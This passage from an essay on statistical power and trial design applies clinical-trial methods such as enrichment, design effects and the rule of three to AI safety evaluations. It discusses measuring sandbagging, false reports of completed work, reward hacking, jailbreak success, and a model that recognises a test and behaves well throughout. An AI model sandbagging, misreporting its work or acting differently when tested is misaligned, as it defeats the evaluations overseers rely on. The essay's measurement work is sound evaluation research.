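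| 25% | 10,800 | 110,000 | about 380 |
| 10% | 73,000 | 744,000 | about 2,800 |

Most safety benchmarks are much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight of them to detect a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. By the formula, detecting that fall takes 4,670 prompts per arm. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, had a 22.6% chance of detecting it, and the largest of the eight, with 2,100 questions, had a 59.3% chance. These figures use a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one. Kaur assumed the failure rates rather than measuring them, and not all eight benchmarks measure harmful answers, so the percentages mainly reflect sample sizes.

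Running both arms on the same inputs can reduce the number of trials needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the reduction depends on how far the same inputs are hard for both arms. Suppose 2% of tasks fail every time and the intervention fixes half of them. The arms then differ only on the fixed tasks, and about 780 tasks run in both arms are enough, compared with 2,300 per arm if the arms use different tasks. If every task instead fails at random 2% of the time, using the same tasks does not reduce the number. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes the power formula and a simulation for cases where the same tasks are easy or hard for both arms.

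### When only some cases can respond

An intervention can only help cases that have the failure. If a share π of cases improve by δ and the rest don't change, the average effect is πδ. For an outcome whose variance σ² is the same throughout, the sample size is

n = 2σ² · (z_α/2 + z_β)² / (πδ)²

so it grows as 1/π². Take a model that solves half of its test tasks and would solve 60% if it stopped sandbagging. If it sandbags on every task, about 385 tasks per arm will reveal an intervention that stops it. If it sandbags on only a tenth of them, the average gain is one point and the trial needs about 39,000 tasks per arm, roughly 100 times as many. The unaffected tasks contribute nothing to the effect, but they contribute as much noise as the others, because the model solves some and fails some for ordinary reasons.

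False reports of completed work are easier to study because an honest report always scores zero and adds no noise. Suppose again that all the false reports come from the tenth of tasks with hour-long test suites, where the intervention lowers the rate from 20% to 10%. A trial on those tasks alone needs about 200 tasks per arm. A trial on all tasks needs 2,300 per arm, of which about 230 have hour-long test suites. Including the other tasks therefore multiplies the sample by about 12 instead of 100. When a failure occurs only in affected cases, the required sample grows roughly as 1/p, where p is the share of cases affected.

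This advantage disappears if the detector flags honest reports, because the number of false flags hardly changes as the failure gets rarer. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 4,500 tasks per arm, while detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 222,000. A failure that is ten times rarer therefore needs a trial nearly 50 times larger, which is closer to the 1/π² rule than to 1/p.

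### Several rollouts on one input

Ten rollouts on the same input are worth less than one rollout on each of ten inputs if some inputs fail more often than others. The loss depends on ρ, the correlation between two rollouts on the same input. For a yes-or-no failure, this is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between the inputs' failure rates, pᵢ:

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / [p(1 − p)]

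If every task fails 2% of the time, ρ is 0, and if 2% of tasks fail every time, it is 1. When a tenth of tasks fail 20% of the time and the rest never do, it is 0.18. With m rollouts per input, the variance of the measured rate is larger than it would be for independent rollouts by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With a ρ of 0.3, ten rollouts on each of 500 inputs have a design effect of 3.7, so the 5,000 rollouts are equivalent to about 1,350 independent ones. Running 100 rollouts per input raises this only to about 1,630, and no number of rollouts per input can raise it above 500 / 0.3, or about 1,667. An experimenter who wants a precise average therefore gains more from new inputs than from more rollouts on the same ones.

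Measured correlations can be this high. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, sampled 20 answers per prompt and found a ρ of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers were as informative as 407 independent ones. Answers to different questions can also be correlated when the questions share material. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, which is a design effect of about nine.

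Repeated rollouts are more useful for finding which inputs are affected. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a prompt based on a single answer from a small Llama model matched the majority verdict from 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and using three answers raised this to 95%.

When both arms run on the same inputs, the experimenter should average each arm's rollouts on each input, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error from how these differences vary across inputs. The subtraction largely cancels the variation between inputs, so the design effect is the wrong correction here. *Who Gets Named* notes that applying it to a comparison of models on shared prompts would make the result look less precise than it is.

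### One trained model per arm

Rollouts from one trained model also share that model's weights. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact (one particular trained model) from the procedure that produced it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times to separate the two. A trial with one training run per arm compares two artifacts. This may be enough for a developer to decide which one to release, but it doesn't show that the training method caused the difference. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) notes that, for its own fine-tuned agents, even a large difference across test cases provides no estimate of how much training runs vary.

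In the earlier example, one training run in ten produced an agent that made false claims in 20% of tasks, and the rest produced agents that never did. If an intervention in training halves the share of bad runs to one in twenty, the average failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, as before. But each run now counts as a single yes-or-no observation, so by the formula each arm needs about 430 training runs.

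Scores from repeated training runs can differ by more than the effect under study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds. Two runs scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7. Using a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, the paper calculates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per arm, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. But three runs give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 28 points, so detecting the largest effect could take anywhere from 3 to several hundred runs per arm.

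For safety training, it also matters which part of training the experimenter repeats. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small base models the same safety training, using two seeds for each. They measured how often jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, worked on the resulting 150 models. The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, although the intervals around these shares are wide. The last two shares are due to chance, and an experimenter who repeats only the safety training on one base model would miss almost two thirds of that chance variance.

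Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, to see whether they would become misaligned in unrelated contexts. Two models showed a significant effect with both seeds and three with only one. Some of this difference between seeds comes from the significance threshold. In one of the three models, the seed without a significant effect still produced a rise of 1.34 points on a ten-point scale, which was larger than a rise of 1.02 that counted as significant in another model.

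A larger experiment better shows the risk of relying on one run. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to give similar outputs to related inputs. They tested these methods on models with planted failures, usually with five seeds per condition. The standard deviations were often larger than the mean effects, so they reported the share of runs that improved. Reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, became rarer in 63% of 175 runs, so one run picked at random would have shown no improvement more than a third of the time. Those runs covered several models and methods, so differences between seeds explain only part of the disagreement. One method, which trains the model's activations to be consistent, reduced reward hacking in all 20 of its runs, by 55 percentage points on average, an effect large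 enough to detect with a few runs.

Sellam and colleagues recommend paired comparisons where possible, testing each base model both with and without the intervention. Their statistical method then resamples both the training runs and the test cases. Standard corrections for clustered data work poorly with only a few runs. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, tests with 11 to 20 clusters and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

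### When nothing fails

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. If the true rate is p and the rollouts are independent, the chance of no failures in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 as the numbers of clean trials needed to bound a failure rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

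Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because people read the upper bound as an estimate. The rule also applies only when no cases are observed. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the upper bound on the rate would have been 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases among that many patients even if the drug was harmless, so they added a control group.

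*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a clean result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a detector with sensitivity Se flags none of n outputs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 / (n·Se). For 299 unflagged outputs, that bound is about 1.15% with a sensitivity of 87%, but about 71% with the 1.4% sensitivity of the monitor in the experiment by Anwar and colleagues.

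### The evidential ceiling

Kaur, in a single-author preprint, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Take two possible failure rates, a worrying one, p_u, and an acceptable one, p_s. The likelihood ratio divides the chance of a clean result at the worrying rate by the chance at the acceptable rate:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the worrying rate by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which any single result could shift the odds within a given testing budget. When a fixed benchmark is used for reassurance, a clean result reaches this ceiling, because no other result favours the acceptable rate as strongly.

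A test of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely to produce no failures if the true failure rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still put 44% probability on the higher one after seeing no failures. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% for the same result, well above both rates.

With 100,000 prompts, a clean result halves the odds of p_u against a rate half as large when

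p_u = ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

or about one failure in 72,000. For anything rarer, 100,000 clean prompts are not enough to halve the odds. More common failures need far fewer. To shift the odds a hundredfold takes 915 clean prompts if the worrying rate is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

These figures follow from the formula, but two of Kaur's comparisons are misleading. Kaur writes that at a 1% rate, 520 prompts with no failures are stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The ratio is correct, at 1.4, but both results favour the lower rate, because one would expect about five failures at 1% and about three at 0.5%. The other comparison is in a table caption, which gives the difference between two attack procedures as two orders of magnitude, while the formula gives a factor of about five per attempt.

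A more serious limitation is that the sample sizes show how strong the evidence from a clean result would be, but not how likely a clean result is. When one failure rate is twice the other, the better model's chance of a clean result is roughly Λ₀, so a model that fails 0.5% of the time would get through 915 prompts without a failure only about 1% of the time. To reliably tell a 0.5% failure rate from a 1% rate, an experimenter has to allow some failures and count them, which takes about 2,000 prompts for a single model at 80% power.

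### Are the trials independent?

Schreiber and Goldstein scored more than a million responses in one academic study, over ten times the 100,000 that Kaur treats as a limit on feasible testing. A million independent trials would lower the boundary to about 1.4 failures per million, but their main benchmark had only 240 prompts, so the responses were far from independent. The number of different inputs usually limits testing more than the number of rollouts does.

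Inputs can resemble each other too. If the 520 prompts come in families of 25 paraphrases with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 3.4, and the prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 1.9%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate. That model gives a bound of about 1.2%, which is lower than the shortcut's but still twice the 0.57% that independence would give.

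Published results often omit the data this correction requires. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that the model did worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of bad responses. The result supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts, but users receive individual responses, and the share of those that are bad can't be calculated from the card.

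Independence fails completely if the model recognises the test and behaves well throughout, because it will then pass 100,000 trials as easily as 100.

Skilled human or automated attackers may do better than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur shows that if a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at a 0.1% failure rate. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the last answer. Someone also has to measure the 90% rate by running the campaign on models known to be unsafe. If it succeeded on two out of two, the true rate could still be as low as 16%, in which case a failed campaign would lower the odds by only about 6%.

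### Does the scoring rule stay fixed?

The ceiling applies to the failure rate under a particular scoring rule. A rule that counts milder cases raises the rate, so the same number of prompts can provide more evidence. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied the score at which a response counted as misaligned from 50 to 90. This changed the measured rates, but not whether they rose or fell after fine-tuning, for all four models and three tasks. A ceiling on the rate is therefore more sensitive to the scoring rule than a comparison between arms, at least in that experiment.

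Counting milder cases can make a trial much smaller. If severe false reports occur in 0.1% of tasks and false reports of any kind in 2%, detecting a halving takes about 47,000 tasks per arm when only severe reports count and 2,300 when all of them do. But an intervention could halve the mild cases and leave the severe ones unchanged, so the smaller trial relies on mild cases as a proxy for severe ones. If a trial finds no false reports of any kind in n tasks, it has also found no severe ones, but the upper bound on the severe rate is still 3/n.

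## Testing on cases more likely to fail: enrichment

Counting milder failures gets more events out of a trial of a given size. An experimenter can also get more events by keeping the strict definition and running the trial on cases where the severe failure is more common, which is called enrichment. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) defines enrichment more broadly, as selecting, before a trial, any population in which a drug's effect, if it has one, is easier to detect. Enrichment makes some trials 100 times smaller and others barely smaller, and it always narrows the population that the result describes.

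### Less noise, more failures or a larger effect

Some selection only removes noise. Doctors running a trial check that patients have the disease, leave out those whose readings swing widely, and look for people who will take their pills. In its blood-pressure trials of the 1960s and early 1970s, the US Veterans Administration gave candidates placebo tablets containing riboflavin, which makes urine fluoresce, and randomised only those whose urine fluoresced at two visits in a row. Experimenters testing a coding agent can similarly drop tasks whose tests pass or fail at random, or whose instructions are so vague that reviewers can't agree on whether a report is false. This selection has to happen before randomisation. The FDA does not accept excluding patients who are later found to have skipped their pills, because patients who take their pills faithfully tend to have different outcomes even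 when the pills are placebos. An experimenter who discards the treated rollouts in which the agent ignored the added instruction makes the same mistake.

Prognostic enrichment selects cases that are likely to have the bad outcome. This increases the absolute effect, so the trial can be smaller, but is not expected to change the relative effect. The first survival trial of the heart drug enalapril enrolled 253 very ill patients, and 44% of those given placebo died within six months. Later trials in less ill patients needed 2,000 to 4,000 people. The AI equivalent is to test on tasks where agents often make false claims, such as tasks with hour-long test suites. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set chosen to be hard for its models, is also prognostic enrichment.

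Predictive enrichment selects cases that are likely to respond to the treatment. The breast cancer drug trastuzumab blocks a receptor called HER2, which about a quarter of breast cancers overproduce. In patients with those cancers, it lengthened median survival by about five months. The FDA estimates that a trial in all patients would have shown a gain of less than two months. Likewise, an experimenter testing the instruction to list every command should use very long tasks, where agents lose track of what they have run, even if false reports are just as common on other tasks.

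One characteristic can predict both risk and response. Severity did so for enalapril, which had a larger relative effect in sicker patients. An AI safety intervention could instead have a smaller relative effect on the prompts that fail most often, if those are the ones it can't fix. In that case, an experimenter who assumes the same relative effect on all prompts will plan too small a trial.

### The gain from a perfect marker

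If only some cases can respond, the rest dilute the average effect, and the required sample grows with the square of the dilution. Richard Simon and Aboubakar Maitournam turned this into a comparison between a trial that enrols everyone and one that enrols only cases with a positive marker, meaning any feature that identifies likely responders. Simon, in *Use of Predictive Biomarker Classifiers in the Design of Pivotal Clinical Trials*, gives the ratio of the two sample sizes as

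n_all / n_selected ≈ f / [γ + (1 − γ)·δ₋/δ₊]²

Here γ is the share of cases with a positive marker, and δ₊ and δ₋ are the effects in marker-positive and marker-negative cases. The factor f accounts for differences in how variable the outcome is. Simon notes that f is close to 1 unless the control group's response rate is very low.

When the treatment does nothing for marker-negative cases, the ratio is f/γ². With f = 1 and a tenth of cases marker-positive, the selected trial is 100 times smaller. If the treatment is half as effective in marker-negative cases, the selected trial is only 3.3 times smaller. The experimenter would also have to screen ten cases for each one enrolled, or about three times as many in total as the unselected trial would enrol. Selection also helps little when most cases are marker-positive. *Theranostics approach in drug development* gives the reduction in trial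 size as about 36% when 80% of patients have the drug's target and 10% when 95% do.

In a planning example from Simon, whether to exclude patients without a marker depends on whether the drug helps them. If the drug halves the death rate in the quarter of patients who have the marker and does nothing for the others, a trial of 107 patients with the marker has 90% power, while a trial of 427 unselected patients has 45%. But if the drug also lowers the death rate by 20% in patients without the marker, the unselected trial has 92.5% power, and there is no reason to exclude anyone.

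Rare failures are the exception Simon mentions. For the coding agent's false reports, f is about 0.12, so selecting the tasks with hour-long test suites shrinks the trial about 12-fold, as calculated earlier. For sandbagging, enrichment shrinks the trial by the full 100-fold.

### Choosing cases with an imperfect marker

No marker for a concealed failure is likely to be perfect. Suppose that 10% of tasks are affected and a detector, applied to the task before any treatment, flags 80% of the affected ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 17% of all tasks (8% that are affected and 9% that are not), so 47% of the flagged tasks are truly affected. This last share is the detector's positive predictive value, ω. Antoniou, Kolamunnage-Dona and Jorgensen (2017), in *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III*, give the sample size per arm for a continuous outcome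 as

n = 2σ² · (z_α/2 + z_β)² / [ω·δ₁ + (1 − ω)·δ₀]²

where δ₁ is the effect in truly affected cases and δ₀ the effect in the others. If δ₀ is zero, selection raises the average effect from 0.1·δ₁ to 0.47·δ₁. The required sample falls by a factor of 4.7², or about 22.

The table applies this to two earlier examples. On affected tasks, one intervention raises a sandbagging model's score from 50% to 60%, and the other lowers false reports from 20% to 10%. The detector with 99% specificity is the same detector with a higher threshold.

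| Tasks in the trial | Truly affected | Sandbagging, tasks per arm | False reports, tasks per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 39,000 | 2,300 |
| Flagged, Se 80%, Sp 90% | 47% | 1,800 | 460 |
| Flagged, Se 40%, Sp 99% | 82% | 580 | 250 |
| Flagged by a perfect marker | 100% | 385 | 200 |

For the rare failure, the 80%/90% detector makes the trial only about five times smaller. Finding enough flagged tasks for both arms requires screening about 5,400 tasks, more than the 4,600 an unselected trial would run. Enrichment is still worthwhile if screening takes little work, such as looking up how long a test suite takes, and experts have to label every report. Enrichment isn't worthwhile if checking the marker takes as much work as a rollout.

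Raising the threshold reduces the number of tasks in the trial further, because that number depends on the predictive value. The stricter threshold also misses more cases, but this only increases the number of tasks to screen. For sandbagging, it cuts the trial to a third of the size and raises the number of tasks to screen from about 21,000 to 24,000. For false reports, it cuts the number of runs by less than half and nearly doubles the screening.

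A detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity works well for choosing tasks, because its mistakes happen before randomisation and affect both arms equally. The FDA makes the same point about drugs. In a trial meant to show that a treatment is better than a control, a poor marker increases the sample size needed but not the chance of a false claim that the drug works. The same detector would be nearly useless for scoring outcomes. If it judged finished reports, halving the rate of false reports from 2% to 1% would look like a cut of about 6%.

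That assurance does not cover trials meant to show that one treatment is no worse than another. A developer might run such a trial before replacing an expensive safeguard with a cheaper one. If a poor marker selects tasks on which the agent would rarely fail anyway, both safeguards will look equally good, and the developer may wrongly conclude that they are.

Selection also makes the outcome detector's estimate of the effect more accurate. Among the 17% of tasks flagged beforehand, the false-report rate halves, from 9.4% to 4.7%. An outcome detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would measure a 45% cut on these tasks, compared with 32% over all tasks, because false positives make up a smaller share of its flags when failures are common. This assumes that the detector's error rates are the same on the selected tasks as on all tasks.

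A poor marker does distort the estimated size of the effect on truly affected cases. The flagged tasks improve by 4.7 percentage points, and the affected ones among them by 10. The relative cut is 50% in both groups, since unaffected tasks never produce a false report. *Addressing Loss of Efficiency Due to Misclassification Error in Enriched Clinical Trials* (Tsai, Lee and Liu, 2016) presents a constructed example with 480 patients, 75% of whom really had the drug's target. The drug multiplied the death rate by 0.70 in those patients and by 1.26 in the rest. An ordinary analysis estimated an overall ratio of 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 1.04, so the trial would have failed. A statistical model that treated the patients as an unlabelled mixture of the two groups estimated a ratio of 0.70 for those with the target, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.93.

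When the ordinary analysis and the mixture model disagree, I would trust the ordinary analysis more. The mixture model has to estimate from survival times which patients lacked the target, and Tsai and colleagues generated the data to fit that model. The ordinary analysis at least gives a fair estimate for the patients who tested positive.

### Designs that need no marker

Sometimes an experimenter can't tell in advance which cases will respond to a treatment. They can then try it on every case, keep the cases that seem to improve, withdraw the treatment, and randomise only those cases. Drug companies used such run-in periods in the 1970s to develop drugs for irregular heartbeat. The method requires an effect that wears off quickly. It suits language models because one rollout does not affect the next unless the developer gives the model a memory. For example, an experimenter could run each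 task five times with an added instruction and five times without it, then run the trial only on the tasks where false reports seemed rarer with the instruction.

A run-in can hide harm. Two large trials of carvedilol, a heart failure drug, excluded patients who could not tolerate it during a run-in, and some of those patients died. The trials established the drug's benefit in the remaining patients, but according to the FDA, they made carvedilol seem better tolerated than it would be in people starting treatment. An experimenter who drops every task on which the instruction confuses the agent will similarly underestimate the instruction's harm. The trial report needs to include the run-in results.

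In a randomised withdrawal trial, researchers randomly assign participants who are already on a treatment to continue or stop it. One such trial showed the effect of nifedipine, a drug for chest pain caused by spasms of the heart's arteries, in only 28 patients. Five of the 15 who switched to placebo had to leave the study early, compared with none of the 13 who stayed on the drug. The trial could be this small because everyone in it was already using nifedipine and the pain returned quickly in those who stopped.

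A developer whose product already includes a safety instruction could remove it from a random 1% of conversations. This measures the instruction's effect in ordinary use, where the model has fewer cues that it is being tested, but it exposes some users to more failures. It counts as enrichment only if the developer limits the removal to the kinds of conversation where the instruction seems to have helped. Otherwise it is an ordinary randomised trial.

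Adaptive enrichment changes which tasks are sampled while the trial is running. An experimenter might start with all kinds of task and plan to drop, halfway through, any kind where the intervention appears to have no effect. The FDA expects experimenters to fix such rules in advance and to correct statistically for looking at the results by arm. Looking only at data pooled across arms is safer. If those data show that affected tasks are rarer than expected, the experimenter can enlarge the trial without any correction.

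A trial can also include the search for a cut-off. A probe of a model's activations gives each task a score, but we may not know how high the score must be before the intervention helps. Trying ten cut-offs and reporting the best one would raise the false-alarm rate well above 5% (it would be 40% if the ten tests were independent, but they aren't, because the groups overlap). *Biomarker-Adaptive Threshold Design* (Jiang, Freidlin and Simon, 2007) proposed a procedure that allows for the search. As *Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine* (Matsui, 2013) describes it, the analyst finds the cut-off with the strongest evidence of an effect, then shuffles the treatment labels several thousand times and repeats the entire search on each shuffled version. The effect counts as significant only if the evidence for it is stronger than what the search finds in the shuffled data.

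Matsui describes an alternative for trials with many candidate features and no obvious score. The experimenter splits the trial's data in two, uses one part to build a rule that predicts which cases respond to the treatment, and tests the treatment on the cases that the rule selects from the other part.

### Prompts selected because they failed

The most natural way to find failing cases is to run the model and keep those where it fails. This can make an intervention that does nothing appear to have a large effect.

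If a model fails 5% of the time on each of 1,000 inputs, one rollout per input produces about 50 failures. An experimenter keeps those 50 inputs as a test set and records the untreated model's failure rate on them as 100%, because they were selected for having failed. The experimenter then applies a useless intervention and runs the 50 inputs again. The model still fails 5% of the time on each, so two or three failures appear, and the intervention seems to have cut failures by 95%.

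This is regression to the mean. The 50 selected inputs were no more likely to fail than the other 950 and failed the first time by chance. The remedy is to use the first rollouts only to select inputs, then run new rollouts in both arms. Both arms will then fail about 5% of the time, which correctly shows no effect. It also shows that selection didn't help, because there were no failure-prone inputs to find.

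If inputs do differ, selection by failure is useful and the illusion is smaller. With an average failure rate p and a correlation ρ between rollouts on the same input, inputs that failed once will fail in fresh rollouts at the rate

r = p + ρ(1 − p)

and a useless intervention compared with the first result will appear to cut failures by 1 − r. With p at 2% and ρ at 0.3, r is 31%. A trial on these inputs has about 16 times as many failures per rollout as a trial on all inputs, at a cost of about 50 pilot rollouts for each input found. Without fresh control rollouts, however, the useless intervention would appear to prevent 69% of failures.

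An imperfect detector can also make this selection. The detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 2.78% of the pilot rollouts, and about 65% of the flags would be correct. If its false alarms fall at random among the honest reports, the flagged inputs would fail in about 21% of fresh rollouts, still ten times the average.

Patients have improved in the same way on treatments that had already failed them. In a trial of the blood-pressure drug captopril, patients whose pressure had stayed high on three other drugs were randomised either to captopril or to the same three drugs again. After eight weeks, 55% of the captopril group had responded, compared with 23% of the group that stayed on the three drugs. Another trial took arthritis patients who had not responded to the painkiller celecoxib and randomised them to celecoxib or to a related drug, rofecoxib. Both groups improved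 promptly and considerably, with no difference between them. The FDA notes that if every patient had switched to rofecoxib, the trial would have led to the false conclusion that rofecoxib works for patients who don't respond to celecoxib.

Developers can overestimate an intervention's effect this way even without planning a trial. A team may collect conversations in which users reported a false claim, add an instruction, replay the conversations, and count how many now go well. Some would have gone well on a second attempt anyway, so the team also needs to replay them without the instruction, ideally several times.

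Even with fresh rollouts, testing only on inputs that failed in the control condition biases the comparison in the intervention's favor. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 inputs always fail without the intervention, and that the intervention fixes all 50 but makes 50 other inputs fail every time. On the selected inputs, the failure rate in fresh rollouts drops from 100% to zero. Over all 1,000 inputs, it is 5% in both conditions. The selected inputs include all 50 that the intervention fixes but leave out the 50 that it breaks. To avoid this, the experimenter can run the pilot in both conditions and keep any input that failed in either. Comparing a new model with an old one on a set built from the old model's failures is biased in the same way.

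### Alzheimer's patients without amyloid

The first large trials of the Alzheimer's drugs bapineuzumab and solanezumab included people who could not have benefited from them. Both drugs are antibodies against amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, but the trials enrolled people by their symptoms, which other diseases can also cause. *Two Phase 3 Trials of Bapineuzumab in Mild-to-Moderate Alzheimer's Disease* (Salloway, Sperling and colleagues, 2014) reported brain scans from a subset of participants. Among those without APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease, 36% had no significant amyloid, compared with 6.5% of carriers. In the solanezumab trials, about a quarter of the scanned patients with mild disease had no significant amyloid.

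The missing marker is unlikely to explain why these drugs failed. If 36% of patients cannot respond, the required sample grows by a factor of 1/0.64², or 2.4. At 25%, the factor is 1.8. Dilution on that scale could hide a small effect, but probably not a large one. Bapineuzumab also failed in carriers, nearly all of whom had amyloid.

Solanezumab's makers tested the explanation directly in their next trial. *Trial of Solanezumab for Mild Dementia Due to Alzheimer's Disease* (Honig, Vellas and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which enrolled 2,129 people and required evidence of amyloid from a brain scan or spinal fluid. Patients on the drug declined about 11% less than those on placebo on a test of memory and thinking, a difference that chance could explain. In the earlier trials, patients with mild disease had appeared to decline about a third less. The company had singled out that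 group partly because its results looked good, so some of the drop from a third to 11% was probably regression to the mean.

Later trials kept the requirement, and some succeeded. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues, 2023) reported 27% less decline over 18 months among 1,795 people with confirmed amyloid. Choosing the right patients made a fair test possible, but it can't fully explain the success, because lecanemab also clears far more plaque than solanezumab did.

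### Returning to the full population

An enriched trial estimates the effect in the cases it selected. To get the average effect over all cases, the experimenter weights each group's effect by the group's share of the full population:

ATE = s·Δ_flagged + (1 − s)·Δ_unflagged

With the 80%/90% detector, flagged tasks make up 17% of the population and their false-report rate falls by 4.7 percentage points, which lowers the population average by 0.8 points. Unflagged tasks lower it by another 0.2 points, because they include the affected tasks that the detector missed, so the true total is 1 point. A trial of only flagged tasks can't measure the effect on unflagged tasks. If the intervention instead raised the false-report rate of unflagged tasks by one percentage point, that would cancel the drop from flagged tasks, but the enriched trial's results would be the same.

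The experimenter therefore has to include some unflagged tasks. A practical design is to sample flagged and unflagged tasks at different known rates and weight each result by one over its chance of selection. If half of the trial's tasks are flagged, estimating the average effect over the full population takes about 1,400 tasks per arm, about 40% fewer than the 2,300 needed in an unselected trial. A trial of flagged tasks alone takes 460, a fivefold saving. It can test whether the intervention works at all, but it doesn't estimate the average effect over the full population.

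The unflagged half of such a trial is better at revealing harm than benefit. Without the intervention, about 0.5% of unflagged tasks end in a false report, so 700 of them produce three or four. That is too few to show whether the intervention halved the rate. But if the intervention raised the rate to 3%, about 21 false reports would appear, which would be a clear increase.

The same weights can adapt a result to a different mix of cases. If flagged tasks are 17% of a benchmark but 5% of what users ask for, the experimenter can weight the flagged group's effect by 5% instead of 17%. This assumes the effect within each group is the same in both settings, which is less likely if the model treats the benchmark as a test.

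The FDA encourages companies to include some marker-negative patients unless earlier studies or a clear mechanism show that they won't respond. But testing a drug in the group left out can be impractical. In early trials, a combination of two older heart drugs, isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine, seemed to help Black patients much more than white patients. The company ran its main trial in 1,050 people who identified as Black, and the FDA approved the drug only for that group. Any effect in white patients was perhaps a third as large, and establishing it would have taken a trial of 16,000 people.

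Including unflagged cases is also the only way to check the marker. Matsui points out that a trial restricted to marker-positive patients can't establish whether the marker predicts response, because it has no marker-negative patients to compare them with. Similarly, an intervention that works on flagged tasks may work just as well on unflagged ones. If researchers select tasks using a detector that recognises only clumsy lies, the trial measures the intervention's effect only on clumsy lies, however carefully experts then label the reports.

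## Estimating how the effect varies across inputs

Enrichment relies on a guess about which inputs will respond to an intervention. With enough rollouts, an experimenter can instead measure the response on each input and look for input features that predict it. An intervention with no average effect may help on some inputs and do harm on others, as often happens with steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations. But noise and detector errors can produce patterns that look just as convincing as real ones.

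### The effect on a single input

For an input x, let p₁(x) be the failure rate with the intervention and p₀(x) the rate without it. The effect on that input is

τ(x) = p₁(x) − p₀(x)

A negative value means that the intervention helps. The effect is heterogeneous if τ(x) differs between inputs.

An experimenter can estimate τ(x) by running input x m times in each arm and subtracting one failure rate from the other. Most drug trials can't make this comparison within a single patient. Doctors can switch a patient with a stable chronic condition back and forth between treatments, but not when the outcome is death or a cure.

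Estimates for single inputs are noisy. The standard error is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/m + p₀(1 − p₀)/m ]

which is 8 percentage points for 50 rollouts per arm and failure rates near 20%. Suppose an intervention lowers the failure rate from 20% to 15% on every input. With 50 rollouts per arm, about a fifth of the inputs would still fail more often with the intervention than without it. A list of inputs that seemed to get worse is therefore weak evidence that any of them did.

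### A test for variation that needs no marker

Although noise obscures the effect on each input, its total contribution is predictable. The variance of the estimated effects is the variance of the true effects plus the average sampling variance, so an experimenter can subtract the part due to sampling:

true spread = √(observed spread² − sampling spread²)

With 200 inputs, 50 rollouts per arm on each input, and failure rates near 20%, the estimated effects will have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points if the true effect is the same on every input. If the observed standard deviation is 15 points, the true effects have a standard deviation of √(225 − 64), or about 12.7 points. The 95% interval for this standard deviation runs from about 11 to 15 points if the effects are roughly normally distributed.

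The corresponding significance test adds up the squared deviations from the average effect, each divided by its sampling variance vᵢ:

Q = Σ (τ̂ᵢ − τ̄)² / vᵢ

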